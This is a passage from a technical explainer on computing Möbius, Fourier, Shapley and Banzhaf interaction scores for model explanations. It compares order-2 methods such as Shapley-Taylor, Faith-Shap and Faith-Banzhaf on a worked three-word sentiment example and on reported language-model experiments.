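Computing every coefficient directly from the definition of m(S) is wasteful because it sums the same values repeatedly. With n players, it takes 3^n terms in total, or about 3.5 billion for 20 players. The fast Möbius transform gets the same result with about 10.5 million subtractions.

The fast Möbius transform processes one player at a time. For each player i, it goes through every set that contains i and subtracts from that set's entry the current entry for the same set without i. After it has processed every player, the table of values has become the table of Möbius coefficients.

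| Set | Value | After the pass for never | After the pass for fails | After the pass for impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| never, fails | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| impress | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| never, impress | −2 | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| fails, impress | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Each pass changes half of the 2^n entries, so the n passes take n·2^(n−1) subtractions, usually described as "on the order of n·2^n steps". The method works because the full conversion table for n players consists of four scaled copies of the table for n − 1, a structure that Grabisch and colleagues call fractal.

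Other transforms that split up player by player differ only in the step applied to each pair of entries. Let a be the entry without player i and b the entry with player i. The Möbius transform replaces (a, b) with (a, b − a), the Fourier transform with ((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2), and the Banzhaf transform with ((a + b)/2, b − a). The Shapley weights do not split up this way, so it is simplest to compute the Möbius coefficients first and then sum over supersets for the sets of interest.

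For 25 players, the fast transform takes about 420 million subtractions. A machine that does a billion per second finishes them in under half a second, while the evaluations take hours. The table takes up about 270 megabytes. SPEX applies the fast Fourier transform only to small blocks of samples. At its standard setting of 256 values per block, each transform takes about 2,000 steps.

### When only a few coefficients are nonzero

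A table of 2^n entries is too large to write down for inputs of hundreds of words, so the conversion uses only a short list of nonzero coefficients. A Fourier coefficient of order t contributes only to the Möbius coefficients of its 2^t subsets. Converting K coefficients of order at most d therefore takes at most K·2^d additions, regardless of input length.

For film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX kept about 82 coefficients on average. If none has an order above 5, the conversion takes at most 2,624 additions. Computing only pair scores takes fewer additions, because a set of five players contains ten pairs.

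A function that needs only a few coefficients in one representation may need many in another. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 only when ten particular words are all present. This effect is a single Möbius coefficient of order 10, but it takes 1,024 Fourier coefficients to represent, each with a size of 1/1,024. Conversely, a single Fourier coefficient of order 10 becomes 1,024 Möbius coefficients, the largest of which is 1,024 times its size.

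A method that keeps only the largest Fourier coefficients would probably discard the ten-word effect altogether. The average error over random masks would be tiny, because only one mask in 1,024 leaves all ten words in place. But the unmasked input also contains all ten words, so the approximation would miss the whole effect there. It is therefore worth checking how well the remaining coefficients reproduce v for the unmasked input as well as for random masks.

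Decision trees offer a shortcut because each leaf applies only when certain players are present and certain others are absent. For example, a leaf that predicts −2 when "fails" is present and "never" is absent contributes −2x_2(1 − x_1) = −2x_2 + 2x_1x_2, so it adds −2 to m(2) and 2 to m(12). Thies and colleagues sum these contributions over all leaves and apply the Shapley or Banzhaf weights directly, which takes a single pass through the trees for any one interaction.

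ProxySPEX first extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients. A tree with d levels of splits can have on the order of 4^d of them, or about 4,000 for six levels and about a million for ten. Thies and colleagues measured their own extraction as orders of magnitude faster. Fourier coefficients are still useful because they show which sets account for most of the variance. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full list on film reviews and captioned images.

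### How errors grow with order

Values often contain errors, which can come from a small background sample, an answer probability estimated from repeated requests, or an imperfect surrogate for the model. A Möbius coefficient of order s adds and subtracts 2^s values, so their errors accumulate.

If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their variances add up to 2^s·σ², so the coefficient has standard deviation σ·2^(s/2). This is 2σ for a pair, 5.7σ at order 5, 32σ at order 10 and 1,024σ at order 20. At order 20, a standard deviation of 0.001 per value therefore produces a typical error about as large as a coefficient of 1.

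Errors can add up to more when they are not independent. If a surrogate is off by up to ε on every coalition, the errors may all line up with the alternating signs, so that they add instead of cancelling. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* bounds the error in a Shapley interaction of order k by 2^k·ε. The bound is 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pair and 1,024ε at order 10.

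A Fourier coefficient is an average, so independent errors in the values largely cancel. If each error has standard deviation σ and all 2^n values are available, the coefficient's error has standard deviation σ/2^(n/2), whatever the order of the set. For 20 players this is about a thousandth of σ.

However, the reduction in noise comes from setting small Fourier coefficients to zero before converting, not from the conversion itself. With 20 players, a Möbius coefficient of order 10 is 1,024 times the sum of 1,024 Fourier coefficients. If all of them are kept, their errors combine to 32σ, the same as in the direct calculation. If only four remain, the error falls to 2σ.

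This is why SPEX estimates Fourier coefficients and converts them afterwards. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues proposed an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius coefficients directly, but they report in the SPEX paper that it fails in practice because the Möbius system amplifies noise.

A similar difference appeared in regressions that penalize large coefficients, where Fourier fits usually predicted the model's output better than Möbius fits. Without the penalty, both would produce the same function, because using all sets up to a given order lets either system represent the same functions. The difference must therefore come from which coefficients the penalty pushes towards zero.

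Noise still limits the conversion at high orders. With 5,000 randomly chosen evaluations, the noise in a Fourier coefficient is about σ/71. Converting that coefficient to a Möbius coefficient of order s multiplies the noise by 2^s, which gives about 0.45σ at order 5 but 14σ at order 10. Setting non-negligible coefficients to zero also introduces errors. Dropping F(123) = −0.75 from the example changes m(12) from 4 to 7 and m(13) from −3 to 0. The new values are the pairs' Banzhaf interactions, so the output would still be labeled "Möbius" but would contain averages over contexts.

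### Sign conventions and misprints

Most mistakes in these conversions are sign errors. If S stands for the masked players instead of the kept ones, Fourier coefficients of odd order change sign and those of even order stay the same. Putting the coefficients with the wrong signs into the formula for m(12) gives 4 × (1.75 + 0.75) = 10 instead of 4. The wrong answer looks plausible because 10 is the interaction of the two words in the intact phrase.

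This mistake is easy to make when reading the SPEX paper, which defines S as the set of masked words but later in the same section uses it for the set of kept words. The paper's conversion formulas hold for the second meaning.

Some authors replace parity functions with Walsh functions, which count the absent members of a set instead of the present ones. Grabisch shows that their coefficients differ from F(S) by a factor of (−1)^{|S|}, so the odd-order coefficients again change sign. In the Walsh convention, "never" has a coefficient of 0.5, and a positive coefficient means that a word raises the score.

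The conversion table in Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX paper contains a misprint. It gives the Banzhaf interaction of any set T as −2F(T), which is right only for single players. The derivation in the SPEX paper, which the table cites as its source, gives (−2)^{|T|}F(T). For "never" and "fails", the misprinted formula yields −3.5 instead of 7, and for the triple it yields 1.5 instead of 6.

The SPEX paper also contains an error. A summary table omits the factor −2 from the formula for the Shapley value, which would give "never" a score of −0.75 instead of 1.5. The derivation in the appendix ends with the correct formula, although one intermediate line has m(S) instead of m(T).

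Checking two sums catches most of these errors. When S means the kept players and F multiplies parity functions, the Fourier coefficients must add up to v(∅), which is 0 in the example. If they add up to the value of the intact input, here 4, the code is using the opposite convention. The Möbius coefficients must always add up to the value of the intact input. Neither check detects a wrong formula for the Banzhaf or Shapley interactions, so it is also worth running new code on the eight values of the three-word example and comparing every column.

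## Restricting the explanation to pairs or low orders

An explanation that stops at order 2 has no term for m(123) = 6, the effect of "never fails impress" as a whole. A method can delete this effect, divide it among the smaller sets by a fixed rule, or choose new scores for the smaller sets that fit the values as closely as possible. People call all three results "order-2 explanations", but they give different scores for the same model.

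The differences come entirely from effects above the limit. A value function is k-additive if all its Möbius coefficients above order k are zero. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that three of the methods below (Shapley-Taylor, k-Shapley values and Faith-Shap) give identical scores for models with no interactions above order k. The proof requires a suitable masking rule. If masked columns take their values from background rows regardless of which columns are kept, a model that only adds up functions of one or two columns has a 2-additive value function. If the replacement values follow the correlations between columns, the value function can contain interactions among three columns that are not in the model.

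### Deleting the higher coefficients

The simplest method computes the Möbius coefficients up to order k and leaves out the rest:

v̂(S) = Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} m(T)

At k = 2 this takes one evaluation for the empty input, one for each word and one for each pair, or 1,276 for a 50-word review. It requires no sampling or regression. The predictions are exact for these masks but can be badly wrong for any other mask. In the example, the six remaining coefficients add up to −2, so the explanation predicts criticism for a phrase the model scores at 4.

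R² measures the fit and equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the values' squared deviations from their mean, so always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0. The eight values have a mean of 0, and their squares sum to 34. Deleting the triple causes one error of 6, so R² is 1 − 36/34 ≈ −0.06.

Longer inputs make the problem worse, because the method extrapolates from one or two words to the whole text. When v(∅) = 0, its prediction for an intact input of n words is the sum of the values of all pairs minus n − 2 times the sum of the values of all single words. In a 50-word review, each single-word value is multiplied by 48, so an error of 0.01 in one of them changes the prediction by 0.48.

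### Sharing out the higher effects by a rule

Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced the Shapley-Taylor index in 2020. It leaves the coefficients below order k as they are and divides each higher one equally among its subsets of order k:

ST(S) = m(S) for |S| < k

ST(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / C(|T|, k) for |S| = k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. "Never fails impress" contains three pairs, so each pair receives 2 of the 6. The pair scores become 6 for "never" and "fails", −1 for "never" and "impress", and 0 for "fails" and "impress". The singles stay at −1, −2 and 2. The scores add up to 4, the value of the intact phrase, and R² rises to 0.65.

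The name comes from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. *Faith-Shap* retraces the derivation, which expands the expected value around x = 0, where x is again the probability that each player is present and everything is masked at 0. The terms below order k are the ordinary Möbius coefficients, and the remainder is assigned to the terms of order k. For pairs, this remainder is the average of the pair's interaction over x with weight 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to contexts with few other words. The interaction of "never" and "fails" is 4 + 6x, and the average x under this weight is 1/3, so the remainder is 4 + 6/3 = 6, the value above.

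The k-Shapley values start from Shapley interactions instead. These do not form an additive explanation by themselves, because the single scores already include shares of every pair and triple. In the example the Shapley values 1.5, 1 and 1.5 and the pair interactions 7, 0 and 1 add up to 12, three times the output. Bordt and von Luxburg remove the double counting one order at a time:

Φ_k(S) = I(S) for |S| = k

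Φ_k(S) = Φ_{k−1}(S) + B_{k−|S|} Σ_{T⊇S, |T|=k} I(T) for |S| < k

The symbol I denotes the Shapley interaction, and B_1 = −1/2, B_2 = 1/6 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. These are the only weights that make the scores add up to the output at every order. Bordt and von Luxburg call the result n-Shapley values, where n is the order, but here n is the number of players.

At k = 2, each word's value falls by half of every pair interaction it belongs to. "Never" goes from 1.5 to 1.5 − (7 + 0)/2 = −2, "fails" from 1 to −3, and "impress" from 1.5 to 1. The pair interactions are 7, 0 and 1, so the total is again 4, and R² is 0.82. Setting k = 3 gives the Möbius coefficients again, as in the earlier conversion from Shapley interactions. So the k-Shapley values range from the Shapley values at k = 1 to the full set of Möbius coefficients at k = n.

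### Refitting the best low-order function

Instead of a rule for sharing, one can ask which order-k scores E(T) reproduce the values best. *Faith-Shap* defines a family of indices as the solutions to

minimize Σ_S μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} E(T))²

where μ(S) is the weight of coalition S. Once μ is fixed, so are the scores.

Faith-Banzhaf gives all 2^n coalitions the same weight. Because parity functions are orthogonal under equal weights, the best fit is the Fourier expansion with all coefficients above order k removed. In terms of Möbius coefficients, with s = |S| and t = |T|,

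FB(S) = m(S) + (−1)^{k−s} Σ_{T⊃S, t>k} 2^{s−t} · C(t−s−1, k−s) · m(T)

The index also has a score for the empty set. In the example it gives a constant of 0.75, singles of −2.5, −3.5 and 0.5, and pairs of 7, 0 and 1. These add up to 3.25, not 4. The fit is off on every mask by 0.75, the size of the discarded F(123), and R² is 0.87.

Faith-Shap uses the Shapley weights. For a coalition of s players, with 0 < s < n,

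μ(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s))

The empty and the intact input have infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly, and the scores other than the constant add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players. The solution is

FS(S) = m(S) + (−1)^{k−s} · s/(k+s) · C(k, s) · Σ_{T⊃S, t>k} C(t−1, k) / C(t+k−1, k+s) · m(T)

For k = 2, each coefficient of order t ≥ 3 adds 6/(t(t+1)) of its value to every pair it contains and subtracts 2(t−2)/(t(t+1)) of its value from each single member. The triple's coefficient of 6 therefore adds 3 to each pair and subtracts 1 from each word. The resulting coefficients are −2, −3 and 1 for the single words, and 7, 0 and 1 for the pairs.

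These are also the 2-Shapley values. The scores agree because there are only three players. Faith-Shap averages a pair's interaction over x with weight 6x(1 − x), the Shapley interaction weights all x equally, and the Banzhaf interaction uses the value at x = 1/2. All three are symmetric about 1/2, so they give the same result for a straight line such as 4 + 6x. A four-player effect makes the line a curve, and the pair scores then differ.

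### What each method predicts for the example

| Set | Deleting m(123) | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap and 2-Shapley | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| never | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | −3 | −3.5 |
| impress | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| never, fails | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| never, impress | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | −2 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |

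Adding up the scores inside each coalition gives the predictions:

| Words kept | True value | Deleting m(123) | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap and 2-Shapley | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| never | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.75 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −2.75 |
| impress | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| never, fails | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| never, impress | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1.25 |
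| fails, impress | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1.25 |
| all three | 4 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| R² | | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Faith-Banzhaf has the highest R² because it minimizes the error that R² measures, in which all eight masks have equal weight. No other order-2 function can have a higher R², so the comparison does not show that Faith-Banzhaf's weighting is better.

There are good reasons to prefer the Shapley weights. Most readers want to know why the model gave its output for the actual input, but Faith-Banzhaf doesn't have to match that output, and on long inputs it gives it very little weight. More than 99% of all masks of a 50-word review keep between 15 and 35 words, so an equally weighted fit mainly describes how the model behaves on text with about half its words missing. Under the Shapley weights, the masks that remove exactly one word have about 13 times the total weight of those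 that keep 25.

The ten-word effect discussed earlier, a rise of 1 that needs all ten words, makes the difference plain. The formulas above give these order-2 scores and predictions, however many other words the input contains:

| Method | Each word | Each pair | All ten kept | Nine kept | Five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
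| 2-Shapley | −0.4 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.89 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.145 | 0.055 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.016 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Faith-Banzhaf captures almost none of the effect, but this barely lowers its R². Faith-Shap matches the intact input but predicts 0.65 when one of the ten words is missing and the true value is 0. Pair scores cannot represent such a jump, so the weights only determine which inputs the error falls on. The 2-Shapley values are least accurate on half-masked inputs, because each word's own score is reduced by half of each of its nine pair interactions.

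A drawback of the Shapley weights is that they force the fit to exactly match v(∅), the value of the fully masked input, which depends on the placeholder and may mean very little. An error in v(∅) or v(N) goes directly into the scores, whereas an equally weighted fit would average it out.

### When the single scores come from nearly empty inputs

Shapley-Taylor matches every single-word mask in the example exactly, but each single score depends only on that one mask, with everything else removed. *Faith-Shap* illustrates the problem with a team of 11 people. Each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, except that a person working alone achieves nothing. Ideally, single scores would be near 1 and pair scores near −0.1.

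| Method | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each person a score of 0, because one person alone produces nothing. It must therefore spread the team's whole output of 5.5 over the 55 pairs, which makes friction look like cooperation. When the friction is 0.2, the full team produces 0, so all Shapley-Taylor scores are 0, even though every team of two to ten people produces something. Faith-Banzhaf comes close on both counts, but its constant term gives an empty team an output of −0.24.

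In another example from the paper, returns increase with the number of participants, except that the first participant gets an unusually high return. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, which has the right sign, while Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29 and the 2-Shapley value is −0.12. Both examples are artificial and depend on an exception for one player acting alone. Masked text can easily produce similar exceptions, though, because a single word among placeholders is very unlike the sentences a language model was trained on.

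Only the Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, a zero score for players without influence, and efficiency for single players, but many indices satisfy these four axioms for pairs. To choose among them, Shapley-Taylor also requires that effects above order k go only to sets of exactly k players, while Faith-Shap requires a best fit. Faith-Shap's requirement seems to me easier to defend to someone who will use the scores to predict masked outputs. It is also practical, because a best fit can be estimated from a sample of coalitions.

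### Fitting the scores step by step

With all 2^n values in hand, the formulas above give the scores directly. Otherwise one estimates them by regression, in four steps.

The first step is to sample coalitions. *Faith-Shap* draws each coalition S with probability proportional to μ(S). Other sampling rules work as long as each sampled coalition's squared error is weighted by μ(S)/p(S), where p(S) is the probability of drawing it. This weighting keeps the target of the fit the same, so the sampling rule affects only the noise. When the budget covers all coalitions of a given size, as it often does for those that keep or remove a single word, one runs the model on all of them instead of sampling.

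Next, build the design matrix, with one row per coalition and one column per set to score. An entry is 1 if the coalition contains the whole set and 0 otherwise. For the example:

| Coalition | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| impress | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
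| never, fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| never, impress | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The next step is to solve the weighted least-squares problem, subject to the condition that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues start by giving every set the same score, chosen so that the scores add up to this total, and then let the regression make only changes that sum to zero. Many programs instead include the empty and intact inputs as ordinary rows with a very large weight. The *KernelSHAP-IQ* paper proves that, for single players, the scores from this second method approach the Shapley values as the weight grows without limit.

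Without the condition, the Möbius coefficients solve the six equations above exactly, and they add up to −2. The condition raises the total to 4. With three players, all six rows have the same Shapley weight, so the best fit spreads the error evenly and every row is off by exactly 1.

The fitted coefficients are the Faith-Shap scores. To get Faith-Banzhaf scores instead, one samples all masks with equal probability, adds a column of ones for the constant, and drops the condition on the total.

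On 15-word film-review excerpts, *Faith-Shap* reports that its regression needed 887 evaluations to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. Sampling needed 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for Shapley interactions. On a bank-marketing table with 17 columns, the figures were 894, 7,368 and 10,422, in the same order. Each method estimated its own index, so part of the gap comes from using regression instead of sampling, not from the indices themselves. In one review, Faith-Shap gave "Never forgot" a pair score of 0.818, although both words had negative scores individually.

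### Getting Shapley values from a low-order fit

A fit with pairs also yields Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues prove in *PolySHAP* that this works for any choice of interactions. One fits all single players plus any collection of larger sets, using the Shapley weights and the condition on the total, and then splits each fitted score equally among the members of its set:

φ(i) = E(i) + Σ_{S∋i} E(S) / |S|

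If the fit uses all coalitions, it gives the exact Shapley values, even when the fitted function matches v poorly. If we include only the pair "never" and "fails", the fit gives −2.25, −2.75 and 1.5 for the words and 7.5 for the pair. Adding half of the pair's score to each of its two words gives Shapley values of 1.5, 1 and 1.5, as before. The pair's score does depend on which pairs we include, since it was 7 with all three.

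The proof uses the fact that fitting a large family of functions to the data by least squares, and then fitting a smaller family inside it to the result, gives the same answer as fitting the smaller family directly. The Shapley values are the best single-player fit to v, so they are also the best single-player fit to any richer fit of v. The richer fit is a sum of known Möbius terms, so the equal split can compute the Shapley values from it.

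The same property completes the earlier explanation of why paired sampling makes pair terms unnecessary for Shapley values. A pair term equals 1 when both players are present. One can write it as half of each player's presence, minus a half whenever exactly one of the two is present:

x_i x_j = x_i/2 + x_j/2 − ½·[exactly one of i and j is present]

The first two parts are the equal split. The bracket has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and every player belongs to exactly one of the two, so the bracket shifts all single scores by the same amount. The condition on their total cancels this shift.

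Fumagalli and colleagues found the same match between orders 3 and 4 in their experiments, and they conjecture that it holds between every odd order and the even order above it. With paired sampling, extra terms therefore start to help at order 3. Adding triples cut the mean squared error of the Shapley values from 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ for a housing table with eight columns, but only from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ for 14-word review excerpts.

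*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) introduces SVAkADD, which fits a k-additive surrogate whose unknowns are Shapley interactions instead of Möbius coefficients. In the design matrix, a word's column holds 1/2 when the word is present and −1/2 when it is absent. A pair's column holds 1/6 when both words or neither are present and −1/3 when only one is. The unknowns for single words are the Shapley values themselves, so no interaction coefficients have to be split among the words at the end.

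Pelegrina and colleagues proved that the method returns exact Shapley values for k = 1, 2 and 3 when it uses all coalitions and the Shapley weights, and Fumagalli and colleagues extended the proof to every k. The k-additive and PolySHAP parametrizations describe the same family of functions, but Fumagalli and colleagues recommend PolySHAP because its matrix is simpler and because the k-additive version has an extra unknown for the empty set, which lets v(∅) influence estimates from a sample.

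### Estimating Shapley interactions by regression

Unlike Faith-Shap scores, Shapley interactions do not depend on k, but for a long time researchers could estimate them only by sampling. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues showed that pair interactions are also the solution to a least-squares problem, provided the orders are fitted in sequence.

The procedure first fits single players as usual, which gives estimates of the Shapley values. It then subtracts that fit's predictions from the sampled values and fits the pairs to the residuals. In this second regression, a pair's column holds −1/2 when exactly one of its members is present and 0 otherwise. The weights also change, to 1/C(n−4, s−2) for coalitions of size s from 2 to n − 2 and a very large number for the rest. The second regression reuses the sampled coalitions, so it needs no new evaluations. Finally, the procedure combines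 the interactions into k-Shapley values.

The three-word example shows how the stages combine, although the theorem requires at least four players. The single-player fit predicts 1.5 for "never" alone. In two pairs, "never" is present and the other word is absent. These pairs have interactions of 7 and 0, so the pair stage subtracts 3.5, which gives −2, the prediction in the table above.

The proof covers only pairs. For triples and higher orders, the formulas are numerically checked conjectures, and they need an extra correction for very small and very large coalitions. A poor estimate of the single-player scores also distorts everything fitted to the remainder.

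A variant fits all orders in a single regression with the single-player weights. It does not converge to the correct pair interactions as the number of coalitions grows, but it was often more accurate than the step-by-step version at small budgets. On two tables with 8 and 12 columns, both versions beat the three sampling methods tested. On 14-word review excerpts, the step-by-step version performed about as well as the best sampling method for pairs and better than it for triples.

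In one of the paper's examples, a neural network predicts the price of a house in San Francisco, and both longitude and latitude have positive Shapley values. In the 2-Shapley explanation, almost all of latitude's contribution moves to the pair. Latitude alone is a weak predictor of the price, but together with longitude it locates the house in an expensive city.

### Computing exact scores from a full table of values

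When an input is small enough to evaluate every coalition, regression is unnecessary, but the computation can still require too much memory. The exact Faith-Shap routine in shapiq builds a table with 2^n rows and 2^n columns, which exhausted the memory of a 64-gigabyte machine at 16 features. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the table by first applying the Möbius transform and then adding the correction in the Faith-Shap formula. The correction's weights depend only on the sizes of S and T, so a program can process the features one at a time while keeping only two running counts.

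For 14 features and order 3, this took 25 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for shapiq. For 20 features it took about eight seconds. The method still needs all 2^n evaluations, so it is mainly useful for providing exact scores to test the sampled fits. The Shapley-Taylor formula in the appendix of Kim and Lee is actually the formula for the Shapley interaction, and gives 7 instead of 6 for "never" and "fails".

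## Choosing the order and measuring what is lost

How much an order-2 explanation loses depends on how much of the model's variation comes from interactions among three or more players. The squared Fourier coefficients add up to the variance of the output over random masks, so summing them separately for each order gives the variance due to single players, pairs, triples and so on.

### Splitting the variation by order

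The share of order k is

share(k) = Σ_{|T|=k} F(T)² / Σ_{T≠∅} F(T)²

In the three-word example, the squares for the single words are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5625. The pairs contribute 3.125, almost all of it from "never" and "fails", and the triple contributes 0.5625. Dividing each total by the variance of 4.25 gives 13% for order 1, 74% for order 2 and 13% for order 3.

The shares also determine the highest R² that an explanation of order k can reach. Faith-Banzhaf, the best fit when all masks are weighted equally, keeps only the Fourier coefficients up to order k, so its R² is the sum of the shares up to that order. In the example, these sums are 0.13, 0.87 and 1.

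Some functions have no low-order part. Suppose the value is 1 when an even number of the three words are present and −1 when the number is odd. Masking a word then raises the value by 2 as often as it lowers it by 2, so the word's average effect is zero. The average interaction of each pair is zero for the same reason. The best additive fit and the best fit with pairs both predict 0 for every mask, so both have an R² of 0. Adding the three-way interaction raises R² to 1.

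An AND function of three words equals 1 only when all three are present. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient has order 3, but single words and pairs account for 86% of its variance.

| Function of three words | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Best R² with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never fails impress | 13% | 74% | 13% | 0.87 |
| three-way parity | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| three-way AND | 43% | 43% | 14% | 0.86 |

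A high R² for pairs means only that pairs predict the output well on average over random masks, so Möbius coefficients of order 3 can still be large.

If the sample contains each mask together with its complement, one can estimate how the variance splits between even and odd orders without fitting a model. Switching to the complement leaves parity functions of even order unchanged and reverses the sign of those of odd order. The covariance between v(S) and the value of the complement is therefore the even-order variance minus the odd-order variance. In the example, this covariance is 2 and the total variance is 4.25, so the even orders have (4.25 + 2)/2 = 3.125 and the odd orders have 1.125, as above. The correlation between the two values is 0.47, whereas it would be −1 if the words acted separately. This check cannot separate order 1 from order 3, but it works for any number of players.

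### R² by order in language models

In the SPEX experiments, Kang and colleagues fitted Banzhaf values (order 1) and Faith-Banzhaf scores (orders 2 to 4) to uniformly drawn masks. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. They computed R² on 10,000 random test masks per input and averaged it over the inputs.

For film reviews, the players were words and the value was the positive-class logit of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge sentiment. Each length group had 20 reviews. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the players were sentences. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the value measured how probable its original answer remained. For DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, the model was the same and the players were words.

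| Inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |

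The blank cells are fits that took too much computation.

For the shortest inputs, the differences between neighboring columns should be close to each order's true share of the variance, because the budget exceeded the number of coalitions for every input of up to 14 players. Most of the test masks had therefore already been used in the fit, so these rows show what each order can represent rather than how well a fit generalizes. For short film reviews, pairs add 12 percentage points, triples 3 and sets of four 1. For short HotpotQA inputs, they add 25, 14 and 7, and 16% of the variance remains above order 4.

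That remainder is surprising because every HotpotQA question in the experiment can be answered from at most three sentences. If the model's output depended only on those three, no interaction could have an order above 3, and a third-order fit would reach an R² of 1 instead of 0.77. Other sentences must therefore also affect the answer's probability, in combination with one another or with those three.

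The film reviews and HotpotQA differ in task, model, type of player and value function, so we cannot tell from the table alone which difference matters most. The DROP row suggests that using sentences as players is unlikely to be the main reason for HotpotQA's low scores. DROP's players are words, as in the reviews, but pairs reach only 0.53, compared with 0.90 for reviews of the same length. The task is a plausible reason, since a sentiment score can largely be a sum over approving and disapproving words, while an answer may need several facts at once. Running one model on both tasks would test this.

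The choice of players can still change the shares greatly. Treating "never fails" as one player in the three-word example raises the order-1 share from 13% to 97%, because the strongest interaction is now within that player.

### Faith-Shap scores below zero

Faith-Shap did much worse in the same experiments. It uses the Shapley weights and must exactly match the model's output on the fully masked and intact inputs. The order-1 column contains ordinary Shapley values.

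| Inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | −19.14 | −2.33 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.23 | −2.28 | 0.40 | |

Even exact scores can have an R² below zero, which is worse than always predicting the mean, if the fit and the evaluation weight coalitions differently. For the earlier effect that needs all ten words, the exact order-2 Faith-Shap scores have a mean squared error of 0.045 over random masks, while the variance of the effect is about 0.001, so R² is about −45. HotpotQA probably has a milder form of this problem. Its value is the probability of the model's answer to the intact input, so the intact input is likely to have an unusually high value, which the fit has to match.

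Estimation error can make the scores worse. With 15 sentences as players, sampling in proportion to the Shapley weights puts a third of the draws on the 30 masks that keep or remove exactly one sentence. Only 17% of the draws keep six to nine sentences, compared with 70% of the random test masks. The fit therefore has relatively little data on the kind of mask that makes up most of the test.

A single very low score can also dominate an average of R², because R² has no lower limit. If 24 of 25 inputs scored 0.6 and the other scored −500, the average would be about −19.

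To find out which cause applies to a particular explanation, one can compute the held-out error with equal weights and with the Shapley weights. If the error is small under the Shapley weights, the scores do what Faith-Shap is meant to do, and R² is low because it was computed with different weights. If the error is large under both, the order is too low or the estimates are poor.

### Choosing the order for Shapley values

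Pelegrina and colleagues compared orders by a different standard: how quickly the Shapley values from a k-additive fit approach the exact ones. They tested k = 1 to 4 on games of 9 to 14 players:

- Two games measured how columns contribute to the performance of a random forest retrained for every coalition (Titanic, 11 columns, and Wine, 13).
- Two explained single predictions (Adult, 14 columns, and ImageNet, 14 image regions).
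- Two measured statistical dependence among columns without any predictive model (Big Five, 12 columns, and Breast Cancer, 9).

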